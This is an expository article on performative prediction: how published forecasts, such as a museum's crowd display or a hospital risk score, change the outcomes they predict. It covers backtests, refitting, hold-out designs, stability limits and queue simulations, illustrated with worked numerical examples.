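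A backtest has a related weakness. It fits a model to earlier records and scores its predictions against later ones, but the visitors in those later records were responding to the old forecasts. Suppose the museum tests a new model that forecasts 900 for the slot. The records show 954 arrivals, so the backtest reports an error of 54. But those 954 people were responding to a displayed forecast of 954. If the museum displayed 900, 970 people would come, and the error would be 70. In this example, the live error of any new forecast is 1 + k times its backtest error, or 30% larger.

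The forecast of 954 would also score better in the backtest than a correct forecast of baseline demand. It is the right number to display while nothing else changes, but the museum shouldn't use it to decide how many staff it would need without a display.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a settled model to an echo chamber. The data it helps produce never contradict it, although another model might do better if the operator used that one instead. Those data generally don't show how the other model would perform.

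### When a warning works

People may respond to a warning more abruptly than to a number. Suppose the museum posts a red warning whenever its model forecasts more than 1,000 visitors, and the warning keeps 300 people away. Without a warning, 1,200 people would come to a free concert. The model forecasts 1,200, so the museum posts the warning and 900 people come. After a few concerts, the museum refits the model, which now forecasts 900 for a concert. The museum then schedules enough staff for 900 people at the next concert and posts no warning, so 1,200 people come.

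Scoring the warnings against attendance makes the problem worse, because every warning that succeeded in keeping attendance below 1,000 is counted as a false alarm. The same warnings would have been counted as correct if everyone had ignored them.

*When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes the same problem in shops. A model predicts that a product will run out, the shop orders more in time, and recorded sales stay flat. The flat record could mean that demand was steady, or that it was volatile and the shop kept enough stock to meet it. The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which a high estimated risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination. The low rate of illness that follows may then suggest that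 nobody needs the vaccine.

One way to avoid the mistake is to make a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. The authorities act whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half, and their action always prevents it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads the authorities to prevent the outbreak and a low one leads them to let it happen. But two conditional forecasts, that an outbreak is certain if the authorities don't act and won't happen if they do, are both right whatever the authorities do. The museum could similarly forecast 1,200 for a concert without a warning and 900 for a concert with one. It needs records from both kinds of concert to learn both numbers.

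### The same fault in hospital models

Medical statisticians have encountered a version of this problem, which *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) traces to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests. A test result can determine whether a patient gets a biopsy, so doctors may never learn the true condition of many patients who tested negative.

Liley and colleagues analyse hospitals that refit a risk score after doctors have acted on the old one. Suppose a score identifies a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer patients need emergency care. An analyst then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their eventual outcomes. Many patients who were originally prescribed the drug did well after stopping it, so the new score understates the drug's risk. If the hospital replaces the old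 score with the new one, doctors have less reason to stop prescribing the drug.

The researchers also examine using the new score alongside the old one instead of replacing it, though that part of their paper was not peer-reviewed. The new score describes patients' risk after doctors have acted on the old one, so it remains correct if they keep doing so. The museum could similarly show the public 1,000 and give its staff the refitted forecast of 940. Staff would then have the right number, but the public would see a forecast 60 too high.

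Two teams simulated refitting with real patient records, both using intensive-care data from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that come true because doctors believe them. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may provide only palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record appears to confirm the prediction. The researchers simulated this by changing the recorded outcome from survival to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it.

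On 31,269 patient records, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did better than one that the researchers updated every year with the altered outcomes. Updating helped when the outcomes were unaltered. In one test, the false-positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model expected to die, kept rising from 20%, while the AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable. The museum's forecasts have the same weakness, since they still rank the five Saturdays perfectly from quietest to busiest but can be 92 visitors away from baseline demand.

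Updating the model on only the most recent year of data was among the worst methods, while keeping the original training data slowed the damage. The damage was also smaller when doctors trusted the model less, just as the museum's records change less when a smaller share of visitors uses the forecast.

A crowd display is more like the models studied in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), because both give warnings that can prevent what they predict. The researchers assumed that some of a model's correct predictions of death led to treatment that saved the patient, then refitted the model on the changed records. They always set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, the share of survivors whom the model left unflagged fell from 44% to 27% after one refit.

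Successful warnings may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive died instead because doctors neglected them. If a tenth of patients die, as in the data that Adam and colleagues used, 1,000 patients would include four or five prevented deaths and about four deaths from neglect. Because the model predicted that the neglected patients would survive, the hospital must flag many more patients to catch 90% of deaths including theirs, so neglect may explain many of the extra false alarms.

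Neither team used records from a hospital that had refitted a model after doctors acted on its predictions. The simulations show how badly the assumed responses would damage a model, but not how often such damage occurs.

Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model can make another less accurate. They simulated a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury, which prevents some deaths. A later model of mortality, trained on the resulting records, performed worse. The museum could affect the gallery across the river in the same way. If two thirds of the 46 people who avoid the museum go to the gallery, the gallery's forecasting model learns to predict about 31 more visitors than the gallery would otherwise get. If the museum then removes its display, the gallery's forecast becomes too high, even though the gallery never had a display and changed nothing.

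### Recording what the public saw

The easiest precaution is to keep a more complete log. Xie and colleagues recommend recording the model's version, its forecast, the rule that turns forecasts into actions, the action itself, any human override and the outcome. The museum should therefore log the displayed number, the rule for rounding it and any message that staff posted by hand. It should also record how many people saw the forecast, because the effect of a given number depends on the share of visitors who use the forecast.

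For a website, this requires little more than some storage and a few software changes. It can be harder when separate systems make the forecast, post it and count the visitors. Vaid and colleagues warn that hospitals may have to stop using their models until they can track which predictions doctors acted on.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proved that even a complete log isn't enough to measure how users respond to the forecast without random variation in the forecast or further assumptions.

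### Keeping some slots without a display

The museum can measure baseline demand directly by hiding the forecast in randomly chosen slots and training a separate model on data from those slots. Liley and colleagues suggest the medical equivalent, a hold-out group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate a risk score. If the hospital chooses these patients at random, this works like a continuing clinical trial.

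Being in the hold-out group can leave people worse off. Patients lose any benefit the score would have brought them, which raises an ethical problem. At the museum, 46 more people turn up in each slot without a display, and everyone waits longer. An emergency department might reasonably withhold forecasts from patients with sprained ankles, but not when waits are very long.

The museum also needs many such slots. With five, its estimate of baseline demand would have a standard error of 36, not much smaller than the gap of 46 it wants to detect. With 28, the standard error would be 15. Postponed visits also distort the results, as they do in a switchback experiment.

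An app can hide the forecast from some users instead of turning off the display for everyone. Fewer people lose the information, but the two groups share a queue, so interference is a problem again.

Natural hold-outs may underrepresent some kinds of cases. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to check a medical model by looking only at untreated patients, since treatment has not changed their outcomes. But doctors are more likely to treat patients with high predicted risk, so the untreated group may contain few of them. Similarly, a museum that switched off its display only on quiet days would learn little about busy ones.

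Deleting the affected records is another option. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, removing the records of every new patient the model expected to die worked almost as well as removing only the records with false outcomes. The museum can't do this if it displayed a forecast in every slot, because it would have no new records left.

### Varying the number a little

Small random changes to the forecast, such as the ±25 or ±100 in the earlier experiment, also make the training data more useful, because the museum can use them to estimate k and then account for that estimate when refitting. The museum has to keep making these changes, or repeat them from time to time, because the adoption share may shift.

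*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that compares outcomes between groups that received different predictions. The test detected an effect in many cases, but in some cases too few predictions were altered to tell whether there was one. A museum that finds no response to a few small changes in its forecasts therefore shouldn't conclude that its training data are free of responses to earlier forecasts.

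Random changes may also reduce trust. Adam and colleagues argue that doctors would not accept them, because a model might then give two similar patients inconsistent predictions. Museum visitors are less likely to notice, but regular users might if the changes were large.

### Putting the forecast into the model

Once the displayed forecast varies, the museum can train a model to predict attendance from the conditions and the displayed number together. For the slot with a baseline of 1,000, it would learn

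D = 1,240 − 0.3F

This gives the right attendance for any displayed number. The museum can also use it to find the self-consistent forecast of 954 without several rounds of refitting.

The equation still depends on the old adoption share, though, which determines the slope of 0.3 and part of the constant, since 1,240 is the baseline of 1,000 plus 0.3 × 800. If the share doubles, the correct equation is D = 1,480 − 0.6F, and the old one will again predict 46 people too many when the display shows 954. The museum also can't use the equation to calculate how many people would come without a display unless it knows that users would then expect 800.

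In a hospital, the corresponding method is to give the model an input showing which patients' doctors acted on an earlier prediction. Vaid and colleagues tried this and found that the model relied too heavily on that input, so it performed worse on new patients. Neither adding the input nor removing those patients from the training data fully restored the model's performance.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*Performative Time-Series Forecasting*, 2023) instead predict the response as a separate step. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecast of many deaths could lead people to travel less, which would later reduce deaths. Their method first predicts how travel will change, then uses that result to predict deaths. They report that it is more accurate than conventional methods. But a museum using this method would still be learning from past reactions, so a sudden change in the adoption share could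 make its forecasts less accurate too.

### Separating demand from the response

The most flexible solution is to estimate each part of the museum's equation separately:

D = D0 − s × b × (F − R)

The museum can estimate baseline demand from time slots with no forecast displayed, the adoption share from app logs and surveys, and sensitivity from experiments. When the adoption share doubles, the museum changes s from 0.2 to 0.4 and keeps its other estimates the same. The new self-consistent forecast is 925, which the museum can display immediately instead of waiting for new attendance records.

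The museum can also use the equation to correct old records, by adding back the visitors whom the display kept away:

estimated baseline = arrivals + k(F − R)

For the settled slot, this gives 954 + 0.3 × 154 = 1,000. As long as R is right, the correction reduces the error for any estimate of k between zero and twice the true value. If the museum estimates k at 0.2, it gets 985, which is 15 too low instead of 46. If it estimates k at 0.6, it gets 1,046, which is as far from the truth as the uncorrected figure.

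Every part of this correction can be wrong. If the museum assumes that R is 900 when it is really 800, the corrected baseline is only 970. R can also change, because people who have used the display for a year may have learned that these Saturdays are busy and might stay away even without a forecast. Attendance would then be below 1,000 after the museum removes the display.

Older records can help with some of this, but Liley and colleagues point out that a change since then can have more than one cause. If attendance has fallen from 1,000 before the launch to 954 now, visitors may be responding to the display, or the museum may have become less popular. An operator who assumes the museum is less popular will refit the model and build any response to the display into it. If the operator instead attributes the drop to the display, they may keep adding back visitors who have lost interest for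 good.

### Learning from chance events

Some operators can't hide or alter their forecasts, and outside researchers rarely can. They can instead use the method by Cheng and colleagues, which uses chance events to separate the effect of a slow hospital display from the effect of the queue. This method can also work for a weekly forecast that depends partly on earlier weeks.

Suppose the museum measures attendance relative to a normal week and forecasts next Saturday's attendance by averaging the latest attendance and the previous forecast. One Saturday, a celebrity visit attracts 100 extra people, some of whom recommend the museum to friends.

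| Saturday | Attendance above normal | Forecast above normal for the following Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 12.75 | – |

On the second Saturday, 45% of the first Saturday's extra attendance remained, or 45 visitors. If 45% had remained again, the third Saturday would have had 20.25 extra visitors. It had 12.75, which is 7.5 fewer.

The difference comes from the forecast. After the first Saturday, it would have been 22.5, half of the extra attendance of 45, but it was 47.5 because 25 was left over from the week of the celebrity's visit. Displaying those 25 extra visitors reduced attendance by 7.5, so k is 7.5/25 = 0.3. The analyst can calculate k without knowing how many people came because of a friend's recommendation.

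Real attendance also varies for other reasons, so the method uses regressions to combine many such episodes. It works only if forecasts also depend on attendance before the latest Saturday. If the museum based each forecast only on the latest Saturday, the second would have been exactly 22.5, and the analyst could not have separated the effect of the forecast from that of attendance. The example also assumes straight-line relationships. Under that assumption, one chance event can be enough if the analyst observes the following weeks, whereas the general proof needs two in a row.

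Cheng and colleagues tried their approach on avocado prices and sales in American regions from 2015 to 2018, with price standing in for the display. They wanted to know how far back an analyst should look when comparing similar weeks. When they matched weeks only on the previous period's sales, they always found both high and low prices. When they matched on sales in the previous nine periods, high prices were missing for combinations of past sales that made up 26% of the data, and low prices for 20%.

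Looking back only one period therefore makes the comparison possible, but it may leave out important influences. The researchers take their results as support for the short history, although they had no experiment to measure the true effect of price. A short history may be a poor assumption for a museum, because people who postpone a visit could come back a month later. School holidays also affect attendance regardless of what happened the week before, so the analyst has to account for them separately.

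Refitting causes a further problem because the method assumes that the rule linking attendance to the forecast stays fixed. If the museum refits its model between the first and third Saturdays, the forecast may change for reasons unrelated to the celebrity's visit. The analyst would then need to know when each refit happened and study the periods between refits separately. If the museum refits every night, there would be no such periods to study, unless the analyst can describe the refitting itself as part of the rule.

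## Why the share of users decides whether forecasts settle

With repeated refitting, the museum's forecast went from 1,000 to 940, 958, 953 and then 954, where it stayed. It settled because only one prospective visitor in five used the display. If four in five used it, refitting would give forecasts of 1,000, 760, 1,048 and 702, each missing attendance by more than the one before. In both cases there is a forecast that would come true, but refitting reaches it only when the response is weak enough.

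### The forecast that comes true

Setting arrivals equal to the forecast in the museum's equation, as before, gives the self-consistent forecast, F*:

F* = (D0 + kR) / (1 + k)

For the museum, this is 1,240/1.3, or about 954. The formula is a weighted average of the 1,000 people who would come without a display and the 800 that users expected. The weight on 800 is k/(1 + k), which grows with the share of users.

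| Adoption share (s) | Aggregate response (k) | Self-consistent forecast (F*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 954 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 925 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 891 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 880 |

Even if everybody used the display, a correct forecast could not bring attendance on this Saturday below 880. A museum that wants only 850 visitors has to sell timed tickets or show a number it knows is wrong.

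In 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper published the same year, replied that a correct public forecast is possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

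Their argument works even if attendance doesn't respond to the forecast in a straight line. Suppose the museum can hold at most 1,500 people. Attendance can't be below a displayed forecast of zero or above one of 1,500. So if attendance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from zero to 1,500, the two must be equal somewhere along the way, by the intermediate value theorem from calculus. The 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several forecasts at once, such as one for each hour of the day.

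The argument shows that a correct number exists, but not that repeated corrections lead to it. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani describe the regress that had made correct forecasts seem impossible, in which the forecaster allows for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. They say that Buck misunderstood the nature of their theorem. At the museum with a share of 0.8, each corrected forecast is further from 891 than the last, but 891 people would still come if the museum displayed 891.

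The museum also has to know which number to display. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in the 1954 argument must know people's whole response to the forecast, including how far they believe it. Each level of belief has its own correct forecast, just as each adoption share does in the table. A correct forecast may therefore exist that nobody can work out.

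### When no number comes true

The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make attendance jump. For example, 1,200 people would attend the free concert, but a forecast above 1,000 triggers a red warning that keeps 300 of them away. Attendance is then 900 if the forecast is above 1,000 and 1,200 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. The closest forecast is just above 1,000, which is about 100 too high.

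*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, gives an example of the same kind. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. Refitting the forecast to each new outcome makes it alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A forecast of one half has the smallest squared error, although the outcome is never one half.

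Rounding can cause the same problem. Suppose the museum's screen rounds its forecast to either 800 or 1,000. With a share of 0.2, showing 1,000 brings 940 people, which rounds to 1,000, so the forecast is right. With a share of 0.8, showing 1,000 brings 760 people, which rounds to 800, while showing 800 brings 1,000. Neither forecast is right, and the screen can't show the correct one, 891. On this Saturday, the rounded forecast works only up to a share of one third, where showing 1,000 brings 900 people, the midpoint between the two numbers.

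Attendance is a whole number, so it cannot vary continuously. This matters little if people have different ideas of "too busy", because raising the forecast by one visitor then changes only one or two people's minds, and some whole-number forecast will be correct to within a visitor or two. A warning that everybody sees at the same moment is a bigger problem because it makes hundreds of people change their minds at once.

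Critics have also questioned what the theorem proves about society. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem is misplaced and that the real burden of his proof isn't mathematical. The objection has some force, because the theorem assumes that people's responses are continuous and predictable, which only evidence about people can support. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

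### Repeating the last attendance

Suppose that a self-consistent forecast does exist and the museum tries to find it by displaying the last attendance figure from a similar slot. Refitting on only the latest records amounts to the same thing. Each new forecast is then

F<sub>next</sub> = D0 − k(F − R)

The self-consistent forecast satisfies F* = D0 − k(F* − R). Subtracting this from the line above leaves

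F<sub>next</sub> − F* = −k(F − F*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from F* by −k. The minus sign makes the forecasts alternate between too high and too low. The distance shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Since k = s × b, the forecasts settle only if s is below 1/b. The museum's b is 1.5, so its share of users must be below two thirds.

| Round | Forecast, s = 0.2 | Forecast, s = 2/3 | Forecast, s = 0.8 |
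|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 940 | 800 | 760 |
| 3 | 958 | 1,000 | 1,048 |
| 4 | 953 | 800 | 702 |
| 5 | 954 | 1,000 | 1,117 |

Each row's forecast is the attendance from the row above. At a share of 0.8, the museum is crowded one Saturday because it displayed a low forecast, and quiet the next because it displayed a high one. Its visitors look erratic even though their habits have not changed.

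A museum with a share of 0.6 and a b of 0.5 also has a k of 0.3 today. But its k could never exceed 0.5, so its forecasts would settle even if everybody used them.

Real swings can't keep growing. Suppose that at a share of 0.8 the response is as before, except that no forecast can keep more than 150 people away. Displaying 1,000 then brings 850 people, displaying 850 brings 940, and displaying 940 brings 850 again. The forecasts keep alternating between 850 and 940 and never settle at 891. An operator who sees swings of a steady size can't conclude that the response is exactly at the limit, since a much stronger response that flattens out produces the same pattern.

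Trouble also starts before the limit. At a share of 0.6, k is 0.9 and the forecasts do settle, but they take 44 rounds to come within one visitor of F*, compared with four at a share of 0.2. Chance makes this worse, because a quiet Saturday caused by bad luck lowers the next forecast, which then attracts a crowd. If attendance varies around its expected level with a standard deviation of σ, the total variation under this routine has a standard deviation of

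σ / √(1 − k²)

With σ at 80, the standard deviation of attendance is 84 at a share of 0.2 and 184 at a share of 0.6. At 0.6, the display would more than double the ordinary variation in attendance, even though the museum is still within the limit.

If a high forecast attracts people, as it might for a festival, k is negative and each forecast errs in the same direction as the one before. With k at −0.3, the forecasts climb steadily from 1,000 to 1,086. If k is below −1, the errors grow until the venue is full or empty.

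### Updating part of the way

The museum can calm the swings by moving only part of the way towards the latest attendance:

F<sub>next</sub> = F + a(D − F)

Here a is the updating rate. At a = 1 the museum uses the last attendance as its next forecast, and at a = 0.5 it moves the forecast halfway toward that attendance. Substituting the equation for arrivals shows that each round multiplies the forecast's distance from F* by 1 − a(1 + k). The forecasts settle only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so a(1 + k) must be positive and below 2.

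At a share of 0.8, k is 1.2 and any rate below 0.91 works. With the rate a at 0.5, the forecasts are 1,000, 880, 892 and 891, so they settle in three steps instead of swinging ever more widely. If everybody used the display, the rate would have to be below 0.8. Since 0.5 is below that limit, a museum that goes halfway each time will see its forecasts settle at any share, and it doesn't need to know what its share is.

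The drawback is that the forecast adjusts more slowly when demand really changes. At a share of 0.2 and a rate of 0.1, more than half of any error remains after four Saturdays. The ideal rate is 1/(1 + k), which makes the multiplier zero so that the forecast reaches F* in one step, but choosing that rate requires an estimate of k.

Averaging has a similar effect. If the museum displays the average attendance of the last two similar Saturdays instead of the last one, the limit on k rises from 1 to 2, and with three Saturdays it rises to 3. If it averages all its records since the launch, each new Saturday counts for less, so the effective updating rate keeps falling and the forecasts eventually settle whatever the share. At a share of 0.8, successive forecasts would be 1,000, 760, 904, 894 and 892. But after a few years, the forecasts would barely respond to a change in demand.

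Visitors can produce the same dynamics without an operator who refits anything. Palacio-Vera models people he calls "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. They revise their expectations after every mistake. If they correct the whole mistake, the crowd swings back and forth forever, and if they correct only part of it, the swings die out. His hermits respond one for one, so k = 1 and the condition a(1 + k) < 2 reduces to a < 1, which agrees with his result. Adding "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, weakens the response and reduces the swings. If everybody is a tracker, any forecast that people fully believe comes true.

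### The theorem behind retraining

The museum displays one number for each kind of slot, and the response to that number is a straight line. The limit on k in this example is a special case of a theorem that covers models with many parameters and responses of many shapes.

 

Perdomo and colleagues study a procedure that, in each round, picks the model with the smallest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. The loss is the penalty for an error, such as its square. They make three assumptions:

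- The response is limited. Changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of outcomes by at most ε, where the size of a shift is the average distance that outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola of curvature γ.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

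If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. For the museum, the parameter is the forecast and the loss is the squared error, so γ and β are both 2. Adding one visitor to the forecast shifts attendance by k, so ε is k. The condition becomes k < 1, which is the limit derived above.

The theorem guarantees convergence only if all three assumptions hold, and the paper gives a counterexample for each assumption that is dropped. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can alternate forever between the two most extreme models, however weak the response. When the operator has limited data in each round, the response must be less than half as strong for the guarantee to apply, which would mean k below 0.5 at the museum, and the model is guaranteed only to end up near the stable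 point.

A related theorem covers gradual updating, but its limit on k is conservative. For an updating rate of 0.5, it guarantees convergence only if k is below about 0.29, whereas the museum's own equation gives a limit of 3. The theorem's limit is lower because it has to hold for every response that fits its assumptions. An operator who knows the shape of the response can often allow a much higher k and still have the forecasts converge.

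All these results also assume that the same forecast always produces the same response. If regular users come to expect busy Saturdays, R rises and the self-consistent forecast changes too.

### When the number is old on arrival

A live display has no rounds, but it can also swing, because people act on a number that is out of date by the time they arrive. *Managing Information in Queues* (Pender, Rand and Wesson, 2018) gives the example of a Florida hospital whose website, at 4:04 p.m., showed the wait as of 3:44 p.m., so the information was 20 minutes old before anyone reading it set out. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (Novitzky, Pender and colleagues, 2019) adds the example of New York's shared bicycles, which may be gone from a station by the time someone who saw them in the app walks there.

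Pender and his co-authors model two identical sites. In total, L people arrive per hour, and each stays for 1/m hours on average. The model has no limit on how many people a site can serve at once, so x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are simply the numbers of people present. Everybody sees the numbers from Δ hours earlier and chooses by the logit formula. The probability of choosing the first site is

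1 / (1 + e<sup>q(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

where q measures how strongly people prefer the emptier site. The original model sets q to 1, and Doldo and Pender (2022), in *Queues with Delayed Information*, allow other values.

#### The critical delay

Let v be the difference between the two sites, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. When v is small, the first site gets about (Lq/2)v fewer arrivals per hour than the second. Writing c for Lq/2, the difference changes at the rate

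dv/dt = −c × v(t − Δ) − m × v(t)

The last term represents people leaving, which always reduces the imbalance. The term with c represents people heading for the site that was emptier earlier. If the delay is short, these arrivals also reduce the imbalance, but if it is long, people keep arriving after the sites have evened out and create an imbalance in the other direction.

On the boundary between settling and swinging, the imbalance neither grows nor shrinks, so it follows a steady wave, v = cos(ωt). Substituting this wave into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives two conditions:

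c × cos(ωΔ) = −m

c × sin(ωΔ) = ω

Squaring and adding them gives ω² = c² − m², and solving for the delay gives

Δ<sub>cr</sub> = arccos(−m/c) / √(c² − m²)

With q = 1, this is the formula in Pender and colleagues. For L = 10, m = 1 and q = 1, c is 5 and the critical delay is 1.77/4.90 = 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. When they ran the model with these values, the two sites evened out at a delay of 0.34 hours and swung indefinitely at 0.4 hours. They also prove that increasing the delay further never restores the balance.

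#### Letting only some people look

These models assume that everybody sees the display. The next step is a derivation from their equations, not a published result. Suppose that only a share s of arrivals use the display and the rest split evenly between the sites. Only the users respond to the imbalance, so c becomes sLq/2. A steady wave requires c² − m² to be positive, which means that c must exceed m. No delay, however long, can therefore cause lasting oscillation if

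s ≤ 2m / (Lq)

With L = 10, m = 1 and q = 1, the limit is 0.2. Above this limit, the tolerable delay shrinks quickly as the share of users grows.

| Share using the display | c | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 0.6 | 3 | 41 minutes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 28 minutes |
| 1 | 5 | 22 minutes |

In this model, a hospital website that is 40 minutes out of date by the time patients arrive would be harmless while half of them used it, but the same website would set off swings once two thirds did.

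The limit c ≤ m is the same as the museum's condition, k ≤ 1. Suppose the display permanently showed one person more at the first site than at the second. The first site would get c fewer arrivals per hour, and the real difference would settle at c/m people in the other direction. This ratio is the aggregate response, k. The museum's Saturdays correspond to a very long delay, because each forecast has its full effect before the next one appears. With a shorter delay, the sites can even out despite a stronger response. At full adoption, k is 5 in this model, and the sites still even out if the delay is under 22 minutes.

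The numbers in the table shouldn't be applied to a real site. With q = 1, a site with one person fewer than the other attracts 73% of users, which is a very strong reaction. For larger sites, q would have to be much smaller. Two museums with 1,000 arrivals an hour and q = 0.01 would produce the same table, because only the product of L and q matters. The model also assumes that arrivals are constant, that the two sites are equally attractive, and that everyone visits one of them.

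Adding sites helps forecasts settle if the sites share the same visitors. Doldo and Pender find that with N sites and everybody using the display, a critical delay exists only if Lq/N exceeds m. Extending the derivation above to N sites limits the share of users to Nm/(Lq), so with four sites sharing ten arrivals an hour, forecasts would settle at any delay if the share were no more than 0.4.

#### Averages and trends

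Many hospitals display a moving average instead of an old reading. Pender and colleagues show that this can also cause swings. With the same values and everybody using the display, the sites even out when the average covers two hours and swing when it covers four. Their equation gives a limit of about 2.1 hours. An average over that window is roughly an hour out of date, far more than the 22-minute limit for a single old reading. It can be this old because averaging also smooths out the peaks that people would otherwise react to. The model doesn't include travel time, which would lower the limit. If the share of users is at or below 0.2, no averaging window causes lasting swings either.

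An operator might instead try to compensate for the delay by showing where the crowd is heading. In the model by Novitzky and colleagues, the display shows the number present plus δ times its rate of change, which extends the current trend δ hours ahead. A moderate δ can remove swings that the delay would otherwise cause. But if δ exceeds N/(Lq), the sites never settle, whatever the delay. In the two-site example that limit is 0.2 hours, so extending the trend half an hour ahead would cause swings even if the delay were short enough for the sites to settle when the display showed only the number present.

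### Publishing a self-consistent forecast

A museum that has estimated k from an experiment doesn't need to wait for refitting to settle. It can forecast baseline demand for each slot, put it into the formula for F* with k and R, and display the result. If randomised forecasts have already given it the equation D = 1,240 − 0.3F, it can divide 1,240 by 1.3 to get F* without knowing R.

The estimate of k will be somewhat wrong. If the museum uses k<sub>est</sub> when the true value is k, attendance will miss the published forecast by

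D − F = (D0 − R) × (k<sub>est</sub> − k) / (1 + k<sub>est</sub>)

| Estimated k (true value 0.3) | Published forecast | Arrivals | Arrivals minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 940 | −60 |
| 0.2 | 967 | 950 | −17 |
| 0.3 | 954 | 954 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 943 | 957 | +14 |
| 0.6 | 925 | 963 | +38 |

Adjusting a forecast for users' response gives a better forecast than ignoring the response, even if the estimate of that response is twice the true value. The adjustment makes the forecast worse only if the estimate is above 0.86, nearly three times the true value. The error is largest on unusual days because it is proportional to the gap between baseline demand and what users expected.

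A change in the adoption share is more serious. If the share rises to 0.8 while the museum still uses 0.3 for k, it will publish 954 and only 815 people will come. The error of 138 is large, but it stays the same every Saturday because the museum calculates the forecast from baseline demand rather than the latest attendance.

The museum can then use the new attendance figures to correct itself. As before, it estimates baseline demand by adding back the visitors whom the display kept away, D + k<sub>est</sub>(F − R), and puts the result into the formula for F*. After some rearranging, R drops out:

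F<sub>next</sub> = F + (D − F) / (1 + k<sub>est</sub>)

This is partial updating at the rate 1/(1 + k<sub>est</sub>), so the forecasts settle if k is below 1 + 2k<sub>est</sub>. With the old estimate of 0.3, the limit is 1.6, which is above the museum's k at full adoption. The forecasts would be 954, 847, 921, 870 and 905, eventually settling at 891, the correct number for the new share. A rough estimate of k is therefore enough to prevent growing swings, but the museum would still estimate baseline demand at 918 instead of 1,000.

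If the museum's estimate of k is uncertain, the most accurate forecast differs slightly from the self-consistent one. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses a forecaster whose predictions influence a policymaker, and shows that the best forecast is generally biased when the forecaster is unsure how strongly the policymaker will react. The same reasoning applies to a crowd. If the museum thinks after an advertising campaign that k is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2, the self-consistent forecast for the average k, 0.75, is 914. But uncertainty about k makes attendance harder to predict the further the forecast is from the 800 that users expected, so a forecast slightly closer to 800 has a smaller average squared error. That error is smallest at a forecast of 907, even though average attendance would then be about 920.

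## What happens in simulations and laboratory groups as the share rises

Hong Kong's display influences only about 3% of walk-in patients, so hospital records can't show what would happen if it influenced most of them. Researchers have raised that share in computer simulations and studied groups of volunteers choosing between roads. Simulations can include unequal hospitals and quiet nights, which the stability formulas leave out, and volunteers can learn from their mistakes.

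### Three hospitals with good and bad predictions

*Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the three public emergency departments on Hong Kong Island, using records of 317,519 visits in 2019. Ambulances bring about 32% of the patients, and the displayed wait times don't affect where they go. Walk-in patients who use the display go to the department with the lowest total of travel time and displayed wait. Other walk-in patients go to the department they can reach fastest. The researchers raised the share of users among walk-in patients from 0 to 100% and ran each version for 5,000 simulated weeks.

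They first gave users perfect predictions, which only a simulation can do, because the computer already knows how long each patient's treatment will take.

| | No users | All walk-in patients use the display |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 78.2 minutes | 55.6 minutes |
| Standard deviation of waits | 65.8 minutes | 37.9 minutes |
| Patients who leave without seeing a doctor | 2.83% | 1.73% |

Each further rise in the share helped less than the one before. The average wait fell by 39% at the most crowded department and by 18% even at the least crowded.

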